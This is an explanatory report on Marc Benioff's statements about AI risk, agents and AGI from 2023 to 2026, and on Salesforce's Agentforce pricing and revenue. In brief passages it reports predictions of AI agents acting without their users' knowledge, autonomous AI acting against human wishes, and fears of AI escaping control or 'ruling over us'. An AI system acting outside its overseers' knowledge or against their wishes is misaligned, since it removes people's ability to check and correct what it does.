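# Marc Benioff's public views on AI risk and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

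## What did Benioff mean by an AI "Hiroshima moment"?

Marc Benioff co-founded Salesforce and is its chair and chief executive. The San Francisco company sells software that businesses use to run their sales, marketing and customer service. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff about AI Abundance*, Benioff rose fast at the database company Oracle before he saw that such software could reach customers over the internet. Salesforce pioneered selling it by online subscription. Benioff also owns Time magazine.

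Benioff made many of his best-known remarks about AI in Davos, the Swiss town where the World Economic Forum gathers heads of government and company chiefs each January. The meeting is partly a policy conference and partly a trade fair. In January 2024, Semafor described a road there where large corporations marketed themselves, mostly by talking about AI. It also described a Salesforce panel at which the musician will.i.am introduced a chatbot as the co-host of his radio show.

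A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is the most famous product built on one. These models sometimes present false statements as fact, an error the industry calls a hallucination. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary.

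### The interview of July 2023

Benioff used the Hiroshima comparison six months before the Davos panel that made it well known, when a journalist prompted it. In *Predictions For AI, Future Of Work*, Liedtke's interview with him for the Associated Press, Benioff called AI probably the most important technology of any lifetime. Liedtke asked whether it was on the scale of the development of nuclear bombs in the Second World War.

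Benioff replied that technologies are never good or bad in themselves and that what matters is what people do with them. Then he said, "Nobody wants a Hiroshima moment to understand how dangerous AI is." He wanted companies, governments and non-governmental organisations to draw up guidelines together.

In that sentence, the "Hiroshima moment" is a catastrophe that would teach people how dangerous AI is. Benioff assumes the danger is real and hopes people will understand it without such a catastrophe, but he doesn't predict there that one will happen.

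Liedtke next asked whether the pace of progress since ChatGPT had surprised or alarmed him. Benioff answered by predicting agents that would be "quite alive and aware" and able to take "massive actions". They would work beside people, extend what they do, and act "without our knowledge". He conceded that nobody was really ready for this. But he described software that acts without its users' knowledge as part of a coming change in how people work with computers, and he ended the interview by saying that he had never been more excited about the industry's future. He was therefore already enthusiastic about agents when he gave the warning.

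The forecast is also hard to reconcile with what Benioff told Alan Murray of Fortune in June 2023, at a New York event for Salesforce's new GPT-branded products. When Murray asked about ChatGPT's disregard for facts, Benioff said that the industry had not solved the problem and was not going to, which was why Salesforce always kept a person involved before anyone pressed send. Agents that act without our knowledge have no such person reviewing what they do, and Benioff did not say how the two ideas fit together.

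### The summit at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023, between the interview and Davos, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Benioff would cite the summit twice on stage as proof that the industry was taking the matter seriously. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The countries present agreed on a declaration about AI's opportunities and risks.

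Salesforce attended, and in a statement for the occasion it asked for regulation in proportion to risk, with guardrails that would not stifle innovation. It described privacy, bias and toxic output as very real challenges today, and added that "others worry about existential risks". The company thus attributed the fear of catastrophe to others eleven weeks before Benioff spoke of an AI Hiroshima in front of the world's press.

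### The panel of 18 January 2024

Benioff gave two long answers in the session, "Technology in a Turbulent World", which Fareed Zakaria of CNN moderated. The other panelists were OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Julie Sweet of the consultancy Accenture, Albert Bourla of the drug maker Pfizer and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister. The World Economic Forum's published transcript, made with speech recognition software, may contain small errors.

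The first responded to a question about what people would still be best at in a world of AI. Benioff joked that an AI might soon moderate the panel, and said this raised the question of trust. He praised the model companies but complained that their models hallucinate. They are fun to talk to, he said, "and then they lie". At dinner the night before, he and his friends had asked an AI about one of the guests, and it listed her as a hospital board member. She told him she was not on the board.

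Benioff said the industry had to "cross the bridge of trust", and that technology leaders had gone to the British summit for that reason. He said technology ministers "from every country" had been there, but Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists only 27 visiting nations. He called the past decade of social media a "shit show" that nobody should want repeated in AI, and hoped for "a good healthy partnership" with regulators. He did not say what regulators should have done about social media, or what he wanted them to do now.

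Toward the end of this answer, he said customers would have to decide whether AI would replace their employees or help them do more. For the time being, he said, AI was "not at a point of replacing human beings". His examples were Zakaria, who might have prepared his questions with ChatGPT (Zakaria said he had not), and his own radiologist, who used AI to help read his scans. A year later, again in Davos, he called agents "digital labor" and said that today's chief executives were likely the last to manage only humans, as Axios reported in *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025).

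The Hiroshima passage is in Benioff's second answer, and what comes before it is equally important. Zakaria had asked Altman about people, including Elon Musk, who fear that the technology will end up "ruling over us". After Altman answered, Zakaria asked Benioff for his view on the question.

Benioff began by citing HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and then the films *Minority Report* and *WarGames*. He said nobody completely knows what will happen. He then said his customers wanted more margin, more productivity and better customer relationships, and that he had just returned from visiting one in Milan.

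The customer was Gucci, whose 300 call centre operators dealt with repairs and replacements. For six to nine months it had been testing Einstein, Salesforce's brand for its AI features at the time. By Benioff's account, staff told him when he visited that revenue was up 30%. Operators who used to handle only service were now also selling, because the AI taught them about the products, and their morale had improved.

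Benioff told this story to show that AI augments workers. AI may well have done so at Gucci, but the story is not much stronger evidence than a testimonial. He was repeating what a customer had told him about that customer's own trial. He did not say which revenue had risen or from what base, and he mentioned no comparison with operators who worked without the software.

Benioff continued his pitch by pointing out that the Forum's own conference app ran on Einstein. He said that Salesforce, unlike the company of "my good friend Sam", did not train its AI on customers' data: "your data is not our product." Tech.co's *Salesforce CEO on AI* reports that he had used the same line in an earlier keynote, alongside the slogan that the AI revolution is a trust revolution.

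He then came back to Zakaria's question. AI had taken a huge leap in a year or two, he said, and "it could go really wrong". He did not want people to get hurt, which was why he had held the safety summit and talked so much about trust. "We don't want to have a Hiroshima moment," he said. The world had already seen technology go really wrong at Hiroshima, and "we don't want to see an AI Hiroshima". He said people should understand the problem now, which made conversations about governance and core values important. He ended by returning to the customers. They would get their margin and their chief executives would be "so happy", he said, as long as everyone did it with the right values.

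The answer runs to a little over 800 words. By a rough count, nearly two thirds of them concern what customers want, Gucci, and Salesforce's products and data policy, while about one in seven belong to the warning. The warning could still be sincere, since an executive who believed in both the products and the danger might well talk about them together. But because the call centre and the bomb came up in the same answer, a listener in the hall would have heard the warning as the serious ending of a sales talk. Trust connects the two parts, because the industry needed it to avoid disaster and Salesforce was selling it.

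### How much the warning asserts

Read strictly, Benioff's remark about an AI "Hiroshima moment" means very little. He gave no probability or date, and he did not describe how the harm would happen or how many people it might affect. Nobody could score the remark as a forecast, because no outcome could show it to be false.

The comparison itself is unclear. Hiroshima is a strange example of technology going wrong, since the bomb worked as its designers intended and a government chose to drop it. Benioff might have feared an accident, a deliberate attack using AI, or a system that escapes human control. In July 2023 he seemed closest to fearing a deliberate attack, when he said that what matters is what people do with a technology. At Davos the question was about AI escaping human control, and he named HAL and *WarGames*, which are stories about machines doing that, but he moved on without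 discussing them.

In 2023 Benioff wanted people to "get our heads around" the consequences of AI, and in 2024 he again wanted to be sure that "we've got our head around this now". The most plausible reading is therefore the modest one, that AI could do shocking harm and people should work out how to govern it before that happens. That view is sensible, but almost anybody at Davos could have applauded it, because it didn't require anyone to give anything up.

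Benioff mentioned regulators in his first answer and Hiroshima in his second, but he never said that AI "without regulation" could bring about a Hiroshima, as he is sometimes paraphrased. In the Hiroshima passage he speaks of "governance" and "core values", and both terms cover what a company does voluntarily. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came much closer to the paraphrase that same week when he warned of an "existential threat" from "the runaway development of AI without guard rails", as Whiting reported in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (2024). Benioff made more definite demands later. In January 2026 he called for a change to Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, as Angelo reported in *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector* (2026). That September he told the AI industry to regulate itself or get sued,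 as Herrera reported in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (2026).

Two of the other panelists had the same few minutes as Benioff, and they did explain how AI could go wrong. Altman said that those who fear the technology were not "guaranteed to be wrong" and that it could go very wrong. Alignment techniques, which developers use to try to make a model act on a chosen set of values, had improved a lot between GPT-3 and GPT-4, he said, but he did not expect the existing ones to work all the way up to much more powerful systems, so somebody would have to invent new ones. Researchers can test that claim. His remedy, which was also OpenAI's business plan, was to release systems step by step so that society could adapt to them.

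Hunt wanted regulation with a "light touch" because he feared that stricter rules would destroy a valuable industry before it had grown. But he also wanted to be sure that a rogue actor could not use AI to build nuclear weapons, which was a literal nuclear risk, whereas Benioff used Hiroshima as a figure of speech. Hunt also worried about a race between great powers that would put much of the effort into arms.

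### What the press made of it

The phrase "Hiroshima moment" had appeared in a headline before, in Business Today's *Salesforce CEO says nobody wants a Hiroshima moment* (July 2023). According to the article's summary, Benioff said that authorities must come up with guidelines, but he had put companies first in his list of those who should write them.

Coverage of the Davos panel varied. Business Insider's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI can't be 'bad' like social media* (2024) led with trust and social media and did not mention Hiroshima. It also reported him as saying that AI "needs to be regulated" to win the public's trust, which is firmer than his hope for a healthy partnership. The Ukrainian business site Mind focused on the Hiroshima remark. According to its article *Mark Benioff*, the technology industry was developing security protocols to avoid a "Hiroshima moment", but Benioff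 had mentioned only a summit and some conversations. Neither outlet mentioned the Gucci call centre. The Forum's own round-up, Whiting's article, quoted ten leaders on AI but not Benioff.

Benioff's other comments on AI that week were mostly not about catastrophe. On the Tuesday he told an interviewer that "all the training data has been stolen", the South China Morning Post reported in *Davos 2024* (2024). As the owner of Time, he had a stake in that argument. The day before the panel, *Salesforce CEO* (Keenan, 2024) described a Yahoo Finance video in which he argued that equal access to AI should count as a basic human right. In the video he also cited the Gucci figure of 30%, complained that AI "lies" and "hallucinates", and called for governance.

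Benioff had already called AI "a new human right" at an earlier Davos meeting, as VentureBeat reported, and had said there that people without it would be poorer, sicker and less educated, according to Pulse Nigeria. That idea is hard to reconcile with the Hiroshima comparison, since nobody proposes universal access to nuclear weapons. The two are consistent only if the danger lies in how people use AI and not in their having it, which is roughly what he had told Liedtke.

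Benioff kept complaining about data after the Davos week. On 28 February 2024, he spent half an hour of Salesforce's earnings call on the problems of AI. Robison (2024) singled out the data problem in the headline, *Marc Benioff unleashed a 30-minute tirade about AI's problems and 'stolen' data*.

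## What did he claim in 2025 about AI agents and AGI?

Salesforce launched Agentforce, its product for building and running AI agents, in September 2024. When Benioff returned to Davos in January 2025, he was calling what such agents provide "digital labor".

### The idea of digital labor

In a 2024 essay for Time, *How new digital workers will lead to an unlimited age*, Benioff wrote that earlier software gave people tools for their work, whereas agents do the work themselves. He described a large retailer in the holiday season whose agents answer customers, monitor stock, reorder goods and coordinate with shipping firms, "all without human intervention". His case for an "unlimited age" rests on the fact that a country's output depends on how many workers it has and how much each produces. Where the number of workers has stalled, he argued, growth has to come from productivity, which agents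 can increase.

Benioff conceded that some jobs would disappear. To reassure readers, he pointed out that the number of Americans with jobs rose from 43 million in 1950 to over 152 million in 2020, despite decades of rapid technological change. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the US population more than doubled over the same period. He acknowledged only that "multiple factors played a role".

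He was blunter in December 2024 on a Fortune podcast, *Agentic AI is a ‘new labor model, new productivity model’* (2024). He said digital workers would be "replacing, in some cases, our human workers", augmenting others, or doing jobs that nobody had done before. His main example was of the last kind. After rupturing his Achilles tendon, he imagined an agent that would text patients to ask whether they had finished their drugs and then book their repeat lab tests. The host, Diane Brady, said it sounded a little like a high-end chatbot.

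Benioff also applied the term "digital labor" to machines. Cloud Wars quotes him describing a ride in a driverless Waymo taxi as digital labor, because "there was nobody in the front seat", and predicting that robots would be the next wave. His use of the term covers both a text message about antibiotics and a taxi, which makes any claim about the spread of "digital workers" easy to satisfy.

### Davos, January 2025

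In an interview with Axios on 22 January, Benioff first claimed that current chief executives would be the last to manage only humans. He added that his customer support staff "don't have as much to do" now that Agentforce was resolving inquiries, and that he was thinking of moving some of them into sales.

He repeated the claim on a panel the next day. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of the Atlantic, asked him what the hardest thing was about transforming Salesforce. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), Benioff instead said he had never been more excited about his job. He then said he had told a meeting of the Forum's business council, which has 250 chief executives, "We are the last CEOs who are only going to be managing humans". From then on, he said, they would manage digital workers as well.

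His evidence was the conference's own app, which included an agent for the first time. The agent recommended what to do based on every session an attendee had ever been to and everything on that year's programme. Benioff said it was "delivering a 95% result" but did not say what the 95% measured. There is no right answer to which panel someone should attend, so the figure could describe satisfied users, correct facts about the schedule or something else. An app that suggests sessions is useful, but few people would have called it a worker before 2024.

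Benioff used more radical phrases later, when Thompson changed the subject to climate change. He first summed up the discussion so far as "the incredible benefits of unlimited workforces". He said AI was becoming a partner that would help deliver a new level of productivity "without a human workforce".

Benioff probably meant productivity gains without a *larger* human workforce, though taken literally his words forecast companies with no people in them. Cooban interpreted him this way in *Today’s CEOs are the last to manage all-human workforces, says Marc Benioff*, a report for CNN, and noted that he still spoke of humans and AI working together, as he had the year before. In the same session, he had praised the Royal Bank of Canada for building agents that augment its staff. The transcript also has many machine errors and a stray full stop in the middle of this phrase, so a word may have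 dropped out.

Benioff gave no warning about AI in the session. He warned about deforestation, warming oceans and plastic, which he called "the nuclear waste of our age". His Hiroshima comparison a year earlier had been about AI. This is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because Thompson never asked him about AI's dangers, as Zakaria had in 2024. Two months before the session, Benioff had also written in the essay on digital workers that autonomous AI without proper oversight could act against human wishes. But when Thompson asked whether AI would be good for the climate despite its energy use, Benioff talked about robots that catch plastic in rivers and didn't address the energy use.

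### Three meanings of "the last CEOs"

The claim about the last chief executives could mean at least three things, and different evidence would bear on each.

| What the claim could mean | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every firm will use some agents | Surveys in which nearly all companies, including small ones, run at least one | New chief executives who still run companies with none |
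| Agents will do a large share of the work | Records showing that agents complete much of what staff used to do, to the same standard | Firms that have used agents for years and need as many staff hours as before for the same output |
| Agents will replace staff | Jobs falling faster at firms that adopt agents than at similar firms that do not, while output holds up | Adopters that keep or add people in the jobs agents can do |

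Benioff's literal words support only the mildest meaning, that every firm will use some agents. He narrowed even that in July 2025, when he told Kahn (2025), in *Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment*, that the burger shop, the dry cleaner and much else in a small town probably wouldn't change much. So the claim is about large companies, whose chief executives he was addressing.

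He has also claimed that agents do 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce. That figure depends heavily on how one counts, since handling half of customer conversations is not the same as doing half of the work. He told Kahn that agents and humans had each handled about a million customer conversations, yet support costs had fallen by only 17%. The agents may have handled the easier conversations. The company also has to pay for the agents, and savings can take time to show up.

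Benioff has given different interviewers different answers about whether AI will replace workers. He told Brady that it would "in some cases". Seven months later he told Kahn that if there was a way to replace people wholesale, somebody would have to explain it to him, because he couldn't figure it out. These statements are compatible, since AI could replace some workers without replacing all of them. But when Salesforce moves a support worker into sales because an agent now answers the questions, it is generous to call that worker augmented, because software has taken their old job, even though they still have a salary.

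The phrase "digital worker" blurs these meanings because it makes buying software sound like hiring. Burleigh (2025), in *CEOs will no longer lead all-human workforces*, recalled that the personnel software company Lattice promised in 2024 to give digital workers employee records, goals and a manager. After an online backlash, Lattice dropped the plan within three days.

### AGI as "hypnosis"

Benioff did not discuss AGI on the Davos panel. His best-known remark about it comes from an episode of the venture capital podcast 20VC posted on 28 August 2025. The host, Harry Stebbings, brought up a claim by David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab, that fewer than 1,000 people could contribute much to building the most advanced systems. Benioff said that "AGI head" sounded like an oxymoron and that he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who used the initials. He said people had been "sold a lot of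 hypnosis" about what would happen with AI.

He had already expressed this doubt around the launch of Agentforce, when he told Masters of Scale's *Marc Benioff* that there was a "fantasyland" in the way people talked about AI. The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff and the AI ‘Fantasy Land’* (2024) took its title from the same image. It first came out in November 2024, but is sometimes dated to February 2025, when The Wall Street Journal released it again. In January 2025, two weeks before Davos, he discussed the "current reality" of AGI on The Logan Bartlett Show's *the Future of Digital Labor & the Agentic Era* (2025), alongside what the show's notes called the multi-trillion-dollar potential of agents. So he was promoting agents and doubting the grander predictions about AI from the start, often in the same conversation.

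Morgan and Semjonova's *Why Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Isn’t Buying the AGI Buzz* gives the fullest version of the argument he made on 20VC. He said a language model is a finite set of algorithms that have become much better, plus "a relatively finite set of data" from the internet. He called the result "very cool" but said it is not a person, is not intelligent or conscious, and has no childhood or compassion. He did not rule out AGI forever, but said "it's not the state of technology today."

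This combines two arguments of very different quality. The point about finite data is an engineering claim that progress might slow if models learn mainly from text on the internet and developers have used most of it. In *What the Agentic AI Era Means for Business* (2025), an essay published on the same day as the podcast, Benioff made the claim explicit, writing that language models were "already brushing against some of their upper limits". Later measurements have tested that claim.

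Benioff's point about childhood and compassion is irrelevant to how close AGI is, because AGI usually refers to what a system can do, and that does not require a childhood. He might reply that reading a room or earning trust takes real feeling, as he suggests in the essay. That would bear on which jobs remain for people, but it would not show that AGI is far off.

His definition of AGI also shifts. In Forward Future's *Our Conversation with Marc Benioff at Dreamforce 2025* (2025), he said in October 2025 that the industry had largely dropped the term because its systems did not meet the original definition, which he described as systems that engineer and modify themselves and run without human intervention. This is a different test from either consciousness or matching people at intellectual work. He also said that language models had a structural limit, and called "world models", which represent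 space, physical motion and cause, the next frontier.

### Can he sell agents and doubt AGI?

Promoting agents is consistent with doubting AGI. An agent that resets passwords or calls back sales leads only needs to do one narrow job well, and companies automated narrow jobs long before language models existed. A large share of the work at a software company might also be narrow enough for agents.

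If agents could provide an "unlimited" workforce able to take over most office jobs, they would come very close to being AGI. Benioff's doubts about AGI are therefore consistent with believing that every big company will use agents, but not with promising a general substitute for human labour.

He also describes the same technology differently depending on whose it is. On 20VC he said that a language model was "not intelligent". But in the essay on digital workers he had offered "intelligent, scalable digital labor", and in the essay published the same day as the podcast he wrote that agents can "reason, adapt, and act on their own". Salesforce's agents run on language models. Connecting a model to company records gives it more information, but it is hard to see how that could enable an unintelligent model to reason.

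Gizmodo's *Marc Benioff Can’t Get Enough of the AI Hype* made this complaint more generally. Gizmodo agreed with Benioff that AI companies had muddied the idea of AGI, but pointed to his claim about how much of Salesforce's work AI does and his description in Time of a revolution in how humans "work, live, and connect". It concluded that he believes in the hype for his own products and "it's just everyone else who is overpromising."

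The best reply to the charge that Benioff only wants to inflate his products is that he has publicly admitted they make mistakes, which a salesman with that aim would be unlikely to do. He told Kahn that models were perhaps 50% or 60% accurate without Salesforce's data and about 90% accurate with it, so "you need the human in the loop". He said that every AI needs a human fact checker. According to SaaStr, he also said on 20VC that reports of doctors growing "intellectually lazy" through dependence on inaccurate AI were a huge warning sign.

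That reply answers only part of the criticism. The admission also promotes Salesforce's product, since the improvement from 60% to 90% is what the company charges for. His figures vary too. In December 2024 he told Brady that accuracy was reaching 95% to 98% and that errors were down to zero "in many cases". He never said what he was measuring, which matters because agents work in several steps. If 90% is the accuracy of each step and the errors are independent, an agent completes a five-step task without a mistake only about 59% of the time.

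Benioff's doubts about AGI also suit Salesforce commercially. If language models are close to their limits, the value moves to whoever holds the customer data and the applications, and Benioff wrote that the biggest advances would come from agents combining models with a company's data. If models keep improving, customers might one day have them write the software that Salesforce now sells by subscription. When Kahn raised that worry, Benioff answered that nobody could show him a business application that AI had built dynamically. *Marc Benioff On The Future Of AI*, published in Chief Executive, a friendly magazine that had once named him CEO of the year, conceded that he was "talking his book a bit". His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong about AGI, but it is a reason to judge the claim on the evidence and not on his authority.

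### Amodei's forecast and the evidence of 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, made a far bolder prediction on the same Davos panel. He guessed that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He based this on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and on models that were starting to match PhD students in mathematics, programming and biology. He expected the physical world, clinical trials and the law to slow the benefits.

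Amodei also took up Benioff's line about the last chief executives. He said Anthropic was working on a "virtual collaborator" that would carry out office tasks over hours or days while a person checked in occasionally, and "we're trying to make that real". The transcript attributes the end of that sentence to Thompson, but it is plainly Amodei's. Amodei had a commercial interest too, because rapid progress in models is as good for Anthropic as a plateau would be for Salesforce.

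METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models could complete tasks of about an hour and that this length had been doubling about every seven months. It has increased a lot since then.

That is very hard to reconcile with models being close to their upper limits in August 2025. Benioff could say that he expected the biggest advances to come from agents, and that agents do long tasks. But he expected those advances to depend on a company's own data, and METR's tasks are mostly software problems that don't need a customer database.

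Amodei's forecast does not expire until the end of 2027. Progress on software tasks alone would not amount to "almost all things". A model that finishes its longest tasks only half the time needs somebody to check the result, so Benioff was right about the need for checking. He was also right that AGI had not been achieved by August 2025, though that was hardly controversial. Gizmodo noted that Sam Altman had also said OpenAI's newest model was not AGI.

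In 2026 Benioff has spoken publicly more about regulation and lawsuits than about AGI, but he has kept to the same division of labour between AI and people. He opened his January essay in Time, *The Truth About AI* (2026), with "Bobbi", an Agentforce system that answers routine calls to two English police forces and leaves emergencies to officers. That month he also used the phrase "simulated intelligence", which seems consistent with his earlier complaint about hypnosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) reported that he interviewed Amodei at Salesforce's annual conference in September about the pace of AI and how it would affect the economy.

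## What did Salesforce have to gain, and did its agents deliver?

For most of its history Salesforce has charged by the "seat", meaning that a customer pays a monthly fee for each employee who uses the software. That worked well while customers kept hiring. But if AI lets a company run its call centre with half the staff, the company needs half as many seats, and Salesforce loses that revenue whether or not it supplied the AI. Charging for the work that agents do could bring in revenue that doesn't depend on how many people a customer employs.

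### From seats to conversations

When Salesforce launched Agentforce in autumn 2024, it charged $2 per conversation. If an agent took over the work of a support employee who handled 500 conversations a month, Salesforce would lose the $165 monthly fee for that employee's seat but gain $1,000, and the customer would save a salary. Benioff therefore had a strong financial reason to welcome "digital labor".

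In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms, introducing credits that worked out at 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order or updating a record. If a conversation takes three actions, the same 500 conversations bring in $150, slightly less than the lost seat. So whether agents can replace the revenue from seats depends heavily on a price that Salesforce has already had to rethink. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* used the company as an example of how complicated the move to charging by use and results may be. At its annual Dreamforce conference in September 2026, Salesforce was tying its prices to business results, according to *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026).

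Salesforce still sells seats, though, including more expensive licences that give human users AI. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Benioff told analysts in December 2026 that seats were "durable". If he is right, most customers are adding agents to their staff rather than replacing staff with them. That is good for Salesforce, but it fits poorly with his talk of productivity "without a human workforce".

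### Microsoft and Anthropic

Agentforce also had a competitor in Microsoft, which sells software for managing customers and announced its own tools for building agents in the same season. Benioff spent that autumn disparaging Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which he likened to Clippy, the cartoon paper clip that used to pester users of Microsoft Office. His complaint that Copilot was inaccurate may have been fair, but he was selling a competing product. Wheatley reported that by December 2026 Salesforce had connected its software to Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT.

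Salesforce also has a financial interest in the companies that build models. Its investment arm has backed Anthropic since 2023, along with other developers such as Cohere. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced "Claudeforce", a partnership that lets sales staff work with Salesforce data from inside Claude, and called Claude "the #1 AI".

These stakes can greatly affect Salesforce's profits. For the quarter to July 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported that earnings per share rose 119%, although revenue grew only 11% and the operating margin slipped. The company's large share buybacks explain only a small part of the increase. Net profit was roughly $3.5 billion, while operating profit was about $2.3 billion. The difference most likely came from a rise in the value of Salesforce's investments, the best known of which is Anthropic.

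Financial interest doesn't clearly explain Benioff's doubts about AGI. If language models were near their limits, Salesforce's applications business would be safer, but its stake in Anthropic would be worth less.

### What Agentforce earns

The usual measure is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date. In its results for the quarter to January 2025, the first full quarter after the launch, Salesforce (2025) gave a single figure for its AI products and Data Cloud, later renamed Data 360, which gathers a company's customer records in one place. Salesforce (2025) reported Agentforce separately, at over half a billion dollars, in its results for the quarter to October 2025. Alpha Spread gives the exact number as $540 million.

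The last column of the table divides Agentforce's recurring revenue by four times the quarter's total revenue.

| Quarter ended | Agentforce | AI and data products together | Salesforce's revenue in the quarter | Agentforce's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | combined only | $0.9bn | $10.0bn | |
| April 2025 | combined only | over $1.0bn | $9.8bn | |
| July 2025 | combined only | over $1.2bn | $10.2bn | |
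| October 2025 | $0.54bn | nearly $1.4bn | $10.3bn | 1.3% |
| January 2026 | $0.8bn | over $2.9bn | $11.2bn | 1.8% |
| April 2026 | $1.2bn | nearly $3.4bn | $11.1bn | 2.7% |
| July 2026 | over $1.5bn | nearly $3.9bn | $11.3bn | 3.3% |

Agentforce has grown quickly but is still a small part of Salesforce. It accounted for a much larger share of the company's recent growth, roughly a quarter of the increase in annualised revenue between the quarters ending in October 2025 and July 2026.

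The combined figure overstates how well the agents did. It more than doubled in the quarter to January 2026, but Salesforce (2026) noted that $1.1 billion of the total came from Informatica, a data management company it had just bought.

Even the separate figure almost certainly includes older AI products, presumably those sold as Einstein. Salesforce said that the half billion dollars of October 2025 was 330% more than a year earlier. That implies a starting point of about $125 million, at a time when Agentforce had been on sale for about a week. From July 2026 the figure also includes Slackbot, an assistant in Salesforce's messaging service Slack, and Headless 360, which gives agents access to Salesforce without its usual screens. The share for Agentforce as launched is therefore probably below 3.3%.

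A reader of the accounts could also make the far bigger mistake of counting all revenue from "Agentforce apps" as revenue from AI agents. Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q1, ups outlook* lists $6.91 billion of quarterly revenue from these apps, more than 60% of the company's total, but most of it comes from long-established sales and service software under a new label. Salesforce (2026) justified the label by saying that Agentforce was now deeply embedded in every application. Dina (2026) reports in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* that the company took the word out of the names of top products in September 2026 and brought back the old name "Sales Cloud".

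*Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026), which credits Semafor with spotting the change, reported that Salesforce's results for the quarter to October 2026 no longer included a separate revenue figure for Agentforce. Salesforce instead pointed investors to "agentic work units", a count of tasks that agents complete. It reported 7.2 billion of them, up from 4 billion in the previous quarter. In August, however, it had given the previous quarter's total as 3.2 billion, so it had already changed how it counts them. The count also doesn't show what customers pay for the tasks. AI bundled into ordinary licences is hard to price separately, so Agentforce's revenue may well have kept rising even though Salesforce stopped reporting it, but outsiders can no longer check.

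### The fear that AI would kill software

Besides lost seats, investors worry that customers of companies like Salesforce might have AI write their software, as Kahn had suggested to Benioff. Or they might keep their records in Salesforce but do all their work through another company's agent, and then resist paying Salesforce much for storage.

Benioff has consistently rejected this. In December 2025 he called the industry's death by AI a "false narrative", according to the headline of CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, and in 2026 he called the idea "crazy nonsense". SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce beats expectations as it doubles down on AI agents* (2026) reported that record revenue that February did not reassure the market because the forecast for the year disappointed. Management evidently thought the market was wrong, because the company then borrowed $25 billion to buy back its own shares,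 as Salesforce (2026) disclosed in May.

AIforce was Salesforce's answer to the threat from other companies' agents. It is software that gives outside agents access to a customer's Salesforce data and processes, subject to the customer's existing permissions, and Salesforce calls it a "trusted enterprise harness". The company introduced the name in August 2026 alongside the Anthropic partnership, and made AIforce a theme of Dreamforce the following month. The defence is sensible but risky. A salesperson who works entirely inside Claude may still need a Salesforce licence, but the employer has a new reason to question how much that licence is worth.

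So far the business looks healthy. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 13%. Without Informatica's $470 million, growth would have been between 8% and 9%. But the forecast for the next quarter fell short of analysts' expectations, and the shares dropped more than 10% after hours. Faisal reported that by then they were down about 27% for the year. Benioff's "nonsense" is right about the present, since software that is becoming obsolete doesn't usually set revenue records. But share prices reflect guesses about later years, and current revenue can't show whether those guesses are right.

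### Do the figures for Salesforce's own work add up?

In July 2025 Benioff said that AI did 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce and that agents resolved 85% of its customer service inquiries. That October he reportedly said that humans and agents had each handled about 1.6 million conversations in nine months. The two customer service claims conflict if the 85% refers to all inquiries, because the October figures imply that humans handled about half.

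The figures are consistent if the 85% applies only to the conversations that agents take on, and agents pass the other 15% to a person. Agents would then have resolved about 1.36 million of their 1.6 million conversations, or between 42% and 46% of all inquiries, depending on whether Salesforce counts a transferred conversation once or twice. That would be a good result for a technology less than a year old, but it is about half of what most people would understand by "85% of inquiries".

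Salesforce (2025) reported a less impressive result earlier, in May, when Agentforce had handled over 750,000 requests on its help site, "cutting case volume by 7%". A case is a formal request that support staff have to work through. Many of the people who talked to the agent would probably have searched the help pages instead of opening a case, so an answer from the agent did not necessarily save an employee from giving one. Growth in the number of customers could also have hidden some of the effect.

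The claim about 30% to 50% of all work is harder to support. Salesforce employed about 9,000 people in customer support, roughly 12% of its staff. If agents did half of that department's work, that would be about 6% of the company's work. To reach even 30% overall, AI would have to do more than a quarter of everything else, including sales, law and management. Benioff may have been thinking of departments such as engineering, where AI writes a lot of code. But a claim about the whole company needs a method of measurement, and he never gave one.

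### From 9,000 support staff to 5,000

Benioff himself is the source for the reported cut in support jobs. On The Logan Bartlett Show in late August 2025, he said he had reduced his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". 20VC posted his remarks about AGI and hypnosis the same week.

Many headlines reported this as 4,000 layoffs, which is more than the evidence supports. Salesforce responded that it was handling fewer support cases, no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and had moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and customer success. Those moves account for only hundreds of the 4,000 posts. Some of the others must have gone when people left and weren't replaced, but Salesforce has not published a breakdown that would show how many people it dismissed.

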